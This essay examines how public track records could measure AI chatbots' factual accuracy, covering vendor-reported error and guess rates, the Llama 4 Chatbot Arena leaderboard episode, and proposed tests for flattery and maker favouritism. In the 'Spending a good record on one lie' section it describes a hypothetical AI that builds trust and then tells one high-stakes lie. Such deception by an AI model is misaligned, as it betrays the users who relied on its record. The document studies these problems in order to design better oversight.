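The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers on voters' questions in 2025 and 2026. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reported that 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error in 2025, such as the wrong candidates or polling place, and that none did in 2026.

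The nonprofit seems to have released both rounds together, so publicity about the first-round score could not have prompted anyone to improve. New models or better search probably explain most of the improvement. The rounds are not fully comparable, because the first covered six states and the second only three. In February 2026 Google also began showing only links for election queries made in private mode, which removed some of its errors by removing the answers. Google was under other pressure too. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* mentions a study commissioned by the *New York Times* in early 2026, which found that Google's AI Overviews often made claims that their sources did not support.

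The answers contained no errors, but they left things out. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9 per cent of the time, and fewer than 40 per cent of answers linked to the state's election website, which the nonprofit considered the most useful thing an answer could include. A public score based only on factual errors would have rated both systems 100 per cent accurate and given the vendors no reason to fix either problem.

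Automatic improvement cannot be the whole explanation, though. Models became much more capable between August 2024 and August 2025, yet they repeated more of the false claims NewsGuard tested. This happened because vendors, wanting more useful chatbots, had stopped them from declining questions. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes on settled facts without any outside pressure, but vendors decide when a chatbot should say that it doesn't know. Public scores, if they have any effect, are most likely to influence that decision.

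### Accuracy figures in release notes

Since 2025, vendors have often reported on factual accuracy in the announcements and system cards for new models. A system card is a vendor's own report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Four examples from 2025 show whose tests vendors used.

| Model and date | What the vendor reported | Whose test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April | False answers to 33% of questions about people, up from 16% for the earlier o1 | OpenAI's |
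| OpenAI GPT-5, August | A major factual error in 4.8% of replies when reasoning at length, down from 22% for o3 | OpenAI's, on samples of ChatGPT use |
| xAI Grok 4.1, November | A hallucination rate of about 4%, down from 12% for the previous model | xAI's, on samples of Grok use |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro, November | 72% of short factual questions right | Google's revision of an OpenAI benchmark |

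All three vendors scored their own models. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing the o3 result, which made the new model look worse than the old one. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made an error in about one reply in 20. In the same month, NewsGuard found that ChatGPT running GPT-5 repeated false claims in 12 replies out of 30. Both figures can be true, because questions about falsehoods in circulation may be a small share of ordinary use. If they made up one question in a hundred, a 40 per cent failure rate on them would add only 0.4 of a percentage point to the overall error rate. Vendors prefer to advertise the figure from ordinary use, which is also more relevant to most users, but outsiders can't check it because the conversations are private.

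Some vendors now report wrong answers separately from questions the model declined to answer. In September 2025 OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compared two of its small models on the same benchmark. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. The newer model would have looked slightly worse if OpenAI had reported only the share of right answers.

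Google's accuracy figure for Gemini 3 Pro did not show how often the model guessed. Artificial Analysis found that it had a guess rate of 88 per cent on the AA-Omniscience test, meaning that when it didn't know something, it nearly always answered anyway. The rate fell to 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro early in 2026. By late October, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), it was 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

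The fall from 88 to 11 per cent within a year could mean that Google saw the score and trained its models to do better, or that it decided for other reasons, such as complaints from business customers, that its models should guess less. Either way, it shows that a vendor can change this number quickly.

Other leading vendors changed their guess rates much less. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, had a guess rate of 50 per cent in the same comparison. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent, down from 81 per cent for GPT-5 a year earlier. If the public score put strong pressure on every vendor, their rates should have drawn closer together, but they now range from 4 to 59 per cent.

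One reason may be that a high guess rate does little harm to a model's overall ranking. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported Astra's 59 per cent guess rate but also ranked the model second on the firm's combined index of many abilities. Developers who look only at that index, or at price, would not see the guess rate. Vendors may also believe that their customers prefer a guess to a refusal, which may be true of programmers who can test an answer in seconds.

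### How to climb a leaderboard without becoming more accurate

Vendors work hardest on the scores that bring publicity, and for several years the most prominent of these was Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64 per cent of their contests.

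In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it second. Meta disclosed in small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who compared the two versions found that the one on Arena gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable one did not. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and tightened their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

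Meta denied training its models on test questions. But in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the months before it launched Llama 4. The Arena's rules let vendors test privately and publish only the version they chose. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but much of their evidence came from the Arena's own data.

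Choosing the best of many versions can raise a rating through luck. After n votes, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If a vendor tested 27 identical copies of a model with 3,000 votes each and picked the winner, the winner's rating would typically be about 13 points too high. To show that this happens, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

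The second is to find out what voters like. If the versions differ in length, tone or formatting, voters really do prefer the winner, and its lead will last. Luck alone could hardly have lifted Llama 4 from 32nd place to second, a gap of more than 100 points. The version in second place seems to have earned its votes through its style of answering.

Data from past Arena contests can also help a vendor climb the leaderboard without making its models more knowledgeable. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mixture rich in this data, its win rate on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its score on a standard test of knowledge did not improve.

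The Arena's operators replied that every vendor could test as many versions as it liked, and that the service was meant to help vendors find the version people prefer. They also objected to a simulation in which picking the best of ten versions raised the top rating by about 100 points, because it treated real differences between versions as an unfair advantage. They were largely right about luck, since they mark ratings from private testing as preliminary until the public version has collected fresh votes, which reduce the effect of a lucky start. Fresh votes don't remove an advantage gained by matching voters' tastes, because new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones, though the site does offer a ranking adjusted for length and formatting.

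LMArena has since begun selling evaluations to AI companies, so, like NewsGuard, it now earns money from some of the vendors it ranks.

A score based on checked facts is harder to raise with a charming style. But private testing would distort it in the same way if a vendor could test 27 versions and publish only the best score. A record-keeper can prevent this by testing only the publicly available product, on a date the vendor doesn't know.

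### When an accuracy claim breaks the law

Vendors who advertise an accuracy figure run a legal risk that they would avoid by saying only that their product "can make mistakes". In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for at least four large Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate and had deceived the hospitals.

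A tester who checks N summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/N. To show a rate below one in 100,000, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one person working full time more than 12 years.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that for five years, whenever it advertised an accuracy measure, it would either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the figure. These terms are close to the minimum for an honest track record, but they apply to one company, and only when it advertises a number.

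The gap between claim and performance was clearer in the second case. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that independent tests had found the tool 53 per cent accurate on general writing, barely better than chance. The Commission said Workado had used a model trained for academic text but sold the tool for all kinds of writing. The final order, in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to write to its customers about the case.

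In both cases the regulator acted on a specific published number, and the vendors were small companies selling specialised tools. The makers of the big chatbots tend to publish either relative figures, such as the percentage reduction in errors since the last model, or scores on named benchmarks, and both are much harder to disprove. Regulators could therefore make honest vendors more careful about the numbers they publish and encourage others to publish none.

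Perplexity's 93.9 per cent falls somewhere in between. It may be correct as a benchmark result, but the legal question would be how an ordinary customer understands it. A customer who took it to mean that the assistant answers 94 out of 100 news questions correctly would have been badly misled. In the EBU study, 30 per cent of Perplexity's answers had a significant problem, the lowest share among the four assistants.

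## What would a record that gets used look like?

Most people don't look up the scores that already exist, so a record that depends on them doing so will probably fail, even if its scoring is good. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, shares this doubt but has published the most detailed designs for such records. Its December 2025 sketches include a tool for rating public figures and a set of tests for AI systems.

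### Rating what people have said

The tool for public figures, which Forethought calls "reliability tracking", would be part of a web browser. Software would gather a person's public statements, take a dated sample and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did and how soon. Readers would see a rating for each kind of statement and a warning about people with bad records, and could open the marks behind each rating.

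Separate ratings matter because accuracy on one kind of statement can hide inaccuracy on another. A chief executive who gives 90 correct sales figures and keeps two of ten promises about launch dates is right 92 per cent of the time overall, but anyone deciding whether to wait for the next product needs the rate for promises, which is 20 per cent.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many statements the software checks and how thoroughly. Marking chatbots' answers could also be cheap. Elsewhere in the sketches, Forethought assumes that a good model costs one to ten cents for every thousand tokens it writes. If marking an answer takes 3,000 tokens, marking 3,200 answers from each of 11 chatbots would cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. A person would need about a year and a half to mark them.

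Forethought also proposes a way to score vague claims, which the Italian politicians made more often after being fact-checked. The software would score a vague claim under each plausible reading and average the results, giving more weight to the likelier readings. GOV.UK Chat's opening "no" about the winter fuel payment is right if the £33,000 pension is the person's whole income, but may be wrong if it isn't. If 70 per cent of readers would assume the pension is the whole income, the answer might earn 0.7 of a point. Vague claims would then count towards the score instead of being left out. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a vendor with a low score will dispute them.

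On controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users pick the sources they trust, or marking the subject as disputed. More people would probably accept a score based on sources they had picked. But a politician might then score 80 per cent with one group of readers and 40 per cent with another, leaving newspapers no agreed figure to print. That would weaken the pressure on the politician, and Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from such pressure, because people who know that lies will make them look bad have a reason to stop telling them.

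A person could protect a high score by making only safe, dull claims or by deleting old mistakes, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes past ones.

Forethought thinks the tool is more or less feasible with today's technology. It worries more that people may not care enough to use it, and that unreliable sources will have every reason to attack the ratings or set up rival tools, with some possibly suing. Its main answer to the attacks and lawsuits is a fully open method. To find people who care, it suggests starting with a small group that badly needs the information, such as finance companies that trade based on what firms say about themselves.

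### Testing for flattery and favouritism

Forethought's "epistemic virtue evals" test AI systems for more than factual accuracy, a problem that better models may largely solve anyway. A chatbot can get its facts right and still flatter its user or favour its owner.

To detect favouritism, testers would use "flip tests", in which they change only one detail of a question. For example, they could describe 100 disputes between a customer and a chatbot's maker, ask the chatbot who is in the right, then repeat all 100 with a rival company's name. If the chatbot sides with the customer 40 times when its own maker is involved and 60 times when the rival is, it is favouring its maker, even if no single verdict is clearly wrong. Testers can detect flattery in the same way by changing the user's apparent opinion.

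Other tests would score calibration and clarity. In a "pedantic mode" test, software would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources. A misleading answer made up of true sentences would lose points.

Forethought wants regular leaderboards written for journalists, since "most people probably aren't going to look this stuff up". It also expects the tests to help developers, since it's easier to train a model for a quality they can measure. To stop vendors from training for the test instead of the quality, it suggests changing the methods from time to time. After each change, though, testers would need to run the old and new methods together for a while to tell whether a lower score came from the system or the new method.

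### Spending a good record on one lie

A good record is also valuable to someone who plans to deceive. Evans and colleagues' *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, considers a system that earns trust with accurate statements and then uses that trust to tell one high-stakes lie.

The lie would barely change an average. A source with 990 correct claims out of 1,000 would fall from 99.0 to 98.9 per cent. The threat of losing its reputation might deter the source. If the lie would gain it G, the chance of getting caught is p, and its reputation is worth V in future business, lying is profitable when G is greater than p × V. A better record raises G, because more people would believe the lie, but it also raises V, because the source would have more to lose. The risk is therefore greatest when V is about to disappear, for example just before the owner sells the company,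 or when the lie is unlikely to be caught.

Record-keepers could score high-stakes claims separately, but there would be few such claims to score. A source that has been right on all 20 of its high-stakes claims might still get up to 14 per cent of such claims wrong in the long run. A source could also build a perfect record so that people believe it when it lies once. Flip tests would reveal a habit of favouring the vendor, but not a single lie. For important decisions, checking a second, independent source protects people better than relying on the first one's record, however good it is.

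### Who would judge the answers?

It is hard to tell what a chatbot intends, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on intent. An AI system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. GOV.UK Chat is built to answer from the official guidance, so its wrong answer about capital gains tax on a house given to a sister would probably count. A wrong answer about a rate that had changed an hour earlier probably wouldn't count.

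They describe several kinds of institution that could apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before release, adjudicators would rule on particular statements, and other bodies would test systems already in use.

A certificate can go out of date with the system's next update. Adjudicators would deal with mistakes from real use, but mostly those that somebody noticed and reported. A chatbot with ten times as many users would also attract about ten times as many complaints at the same accuracy, so a count of upheld complaints means little without the number of answers the chatbot gave. Regular testing of systems in use avoids these problems, and its published results would be a public track record.

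Any such body has some power to decide what counts as true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship and propaganda. On questions that evaluators can't settle, they suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing cautious ones. A chatbot could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people disagree, but it would be penalised for stating flatly that a high minimum wage has no effect on jobs.

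A reader discussing *Truthful AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people also disagree about which questions are controversial, so partisans might reject even the cautious version. A contributor to an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper pointed out that people can ask an AI system for the best opposing argument or how it would bet, but conceded that some people won't ask and that the system's replies may have the same political bias.

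A record limited to deadlines, tax thresholds and official figures would avoid most of these disputes and still cover many of the questions where one wrong answer can make someone lose money or the chance to vote.

### Readers who act for other people

Almost nobody looks at weather satellite data, but many people get better forecasts because of it. Forethought uses this comparison to argue that a record could help people indirectly, through experts and other software. Each would use it differently.

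A journalist could check the record when a vendor launches a model or when a score drops, and report the score along with the subject and date of the test. That coverage could hurt the vendor's reputation even if no reader opened the record.

A buyer could write the score into a contract, for instance by reserving the right to leave if accuracy on tax questions falls below 90 per cent. The contract would have to allow for chance, because a system that is truly 90 per cent accurate will score below 90 in nearly half of 600-question tests, but below 88 in only about one in 20. If the contract promised 90 per cent but let the buyer leave only when the score fell below 88, a vendor whose system met the promise would rarely lose the contract by chance.

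An insurer could use a public accuracy record to set premiums. Suppose a firm's chatbot gives customers 100,000 answers a year, 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, and one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a claim of £2,000. The insurer should expect five claims a year, or £10,000. If 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, it should expect £20,000, and the higher premium would give the firm a reason to change systems. The record would supply only the error rate, so the insurer would need its own files to estimate how often errors lead to claims. It would also need to allow for the chance that one bad update leads many customers to claim at once.

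A regulator could use a record to decide which vendors to inspect, or to compare an advertised figure with an independent one, as in the American cases against Pieces and Workado. The agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, already collects information of this kind about AI vendors. It is trying out AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, reports that in the first three months the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

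In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinician review raised that to 84 per cent. So clinicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of that gap may be deliberate, since a cautious system should pass doubtful cases to a person. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which is a good reason to keep counting the reversals.

People have to do the least when software routes each question to the system with the best score on its topic. In the earlier example of two systems, one better at passports and the other at tax, a perfect router got 93 per cent of questions right, against 85 per cent for the better system. A router that misjudged the topic one time in ten would still get about 91 per cent right, and it would lose its advantage only if it misjudged nearly four in ten. Vendors with poor scores on a topic would lose that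 traffic at once, so routing could put more pressure on them than any badge.

### What the law makes vendors disclose

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires vendors of "high-risk" AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics they used to measure accuracy. High-risk systems include many that employers use to screen job applicants, banks use to judge creditworthiness, and public bodies use to decide who qualifies for benefits, as well as many AI systems in medical devices and other regulated products.

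Vendors do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The declared figure will help an employer or a bank compare products, but it will not be a track record. The vendor does the testing and has a lot of freedom in choosing the metric, and a job applicant the system rejects may never see the instructions. A general chatbot that explains pension rules would probably not count as high-risk. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a public database that includes the instructions for many high-risk systems. Anyone who saved each edition could build a dated series of the vendors' own figures.

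The United States introduced a similar duty for medical software and is now dropping it. In December 2023, the American health department announced transparency requirements for AI in certified health software (HHS, 2023). From January 2025, developers of predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it.

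In December 2025 the department's health technology office proposed removing 34 of the 60 requirements for certified health software and dropping these AI disclosures, often called "model cards". The final rule, published in October 2026, removes only 14 of the 60. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. The rule still drops the AI disclosures, effective 28 December 2026.

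According to Nonalgorithmic, one of the office's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients. That is plausible, because a doctor on a night shift has little time to read up to 31 items about an alert she can't replace. Healthcare Dive also reported in 2023 that developers had to show the information only to a limited set of users. When the office proposed ending the requirement, Healthcare Dive quoted its argument that no public evidence showed the disclosures had improved care. This is a weaker reason, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year by then.

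Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters said that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy software, oversee it and check its safety. Neither side seems to have counted how often anyone opened a model card. The commenters' argument is still plausible, because a purchasing team needs to read the information only once, before the hospital decides what to buy.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the same 31 items in their contracts and again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital may have to accept the product as offered. Hospitals that negotiate separately may also end up with figures they can't compare. A public record of the tools' performance would help small hospitals most.

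### One number or many

Journalists want one number, but routers need topic scores. A single number depends on the mix of questions behind it. In the routing example, if half of the questions concern passports, the system that is better at tax scores 85 per cent and the other scores 80. If four in five questions concern passports, the tax system scores 82 per cent and the other scores about 90. A record-keeper who publishes only a total therefore partly decides which system ranks first by choosing the mix.

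Topic scores avoid that choice but need more answers. If testers grade 600 answers a month, a system that is 90 per cent accurate has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. If those answers are split evenly across 12 topics, the margin for each topic is about 8 points, too wide to tell good systems apart. Using six months of answers would narrow it to 3.4 points, but the scores would be slow to show the effect of an update. A sensible compromise is a monthly overall score, with a stated mix of questions, and topic scores that cover the past six months.

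### Public or secret questions

Outsiders can check a score only if they can see the questions, and Forethought considers an auditable method essential to trust. But vendors can train on published questions or fix only the answers to those questions. Secret questions don't stay secret for long, because testers have to type them into the vendor's product, and the vendor can store them.

Record-keepers could use each question for a short time and then publish it with the reference answer and every system's reply. To prove that they had not changed the questions after seeing the results, they could publish a cryptographic hash beforehand. This is a short code computed from the text, and it would change if even one word did. Vendors could still dispute a mark once the questions were published. Any old questions kept for comparison would have to stay secret and be replaced once vendors could have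 identified them.

### Who pays

AI marking is cheap, so most of the money would go to people who write questions, confirm the reference answers and check a sample of the marks. Vendors have the money, but a record-keeper who depends on them has a reason to score them leniently. NewsGuard and LMArena already sell services to companies they score. Charging readers would shrink an audience that is already small. Finance companies might pay well, as Forethought suggests, but they would probably want to hide the results from their competitors. A government could pay, but its own chatbot might be among the systems scored, and the Medicare trial shows that officials may withhold bad results.

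Organisations that buy AI systems have the best reason to want accurate scores, because they have to deal with the mistakes. If 200 councils and hospitals each contributed £1,000 a year, they could employ about four people. Some would be tempted to let others pay and then read the results for free. To reward those who paid, the group could give its members the scores three months before publishing them. The public would still get a complete record, though always three months behind.
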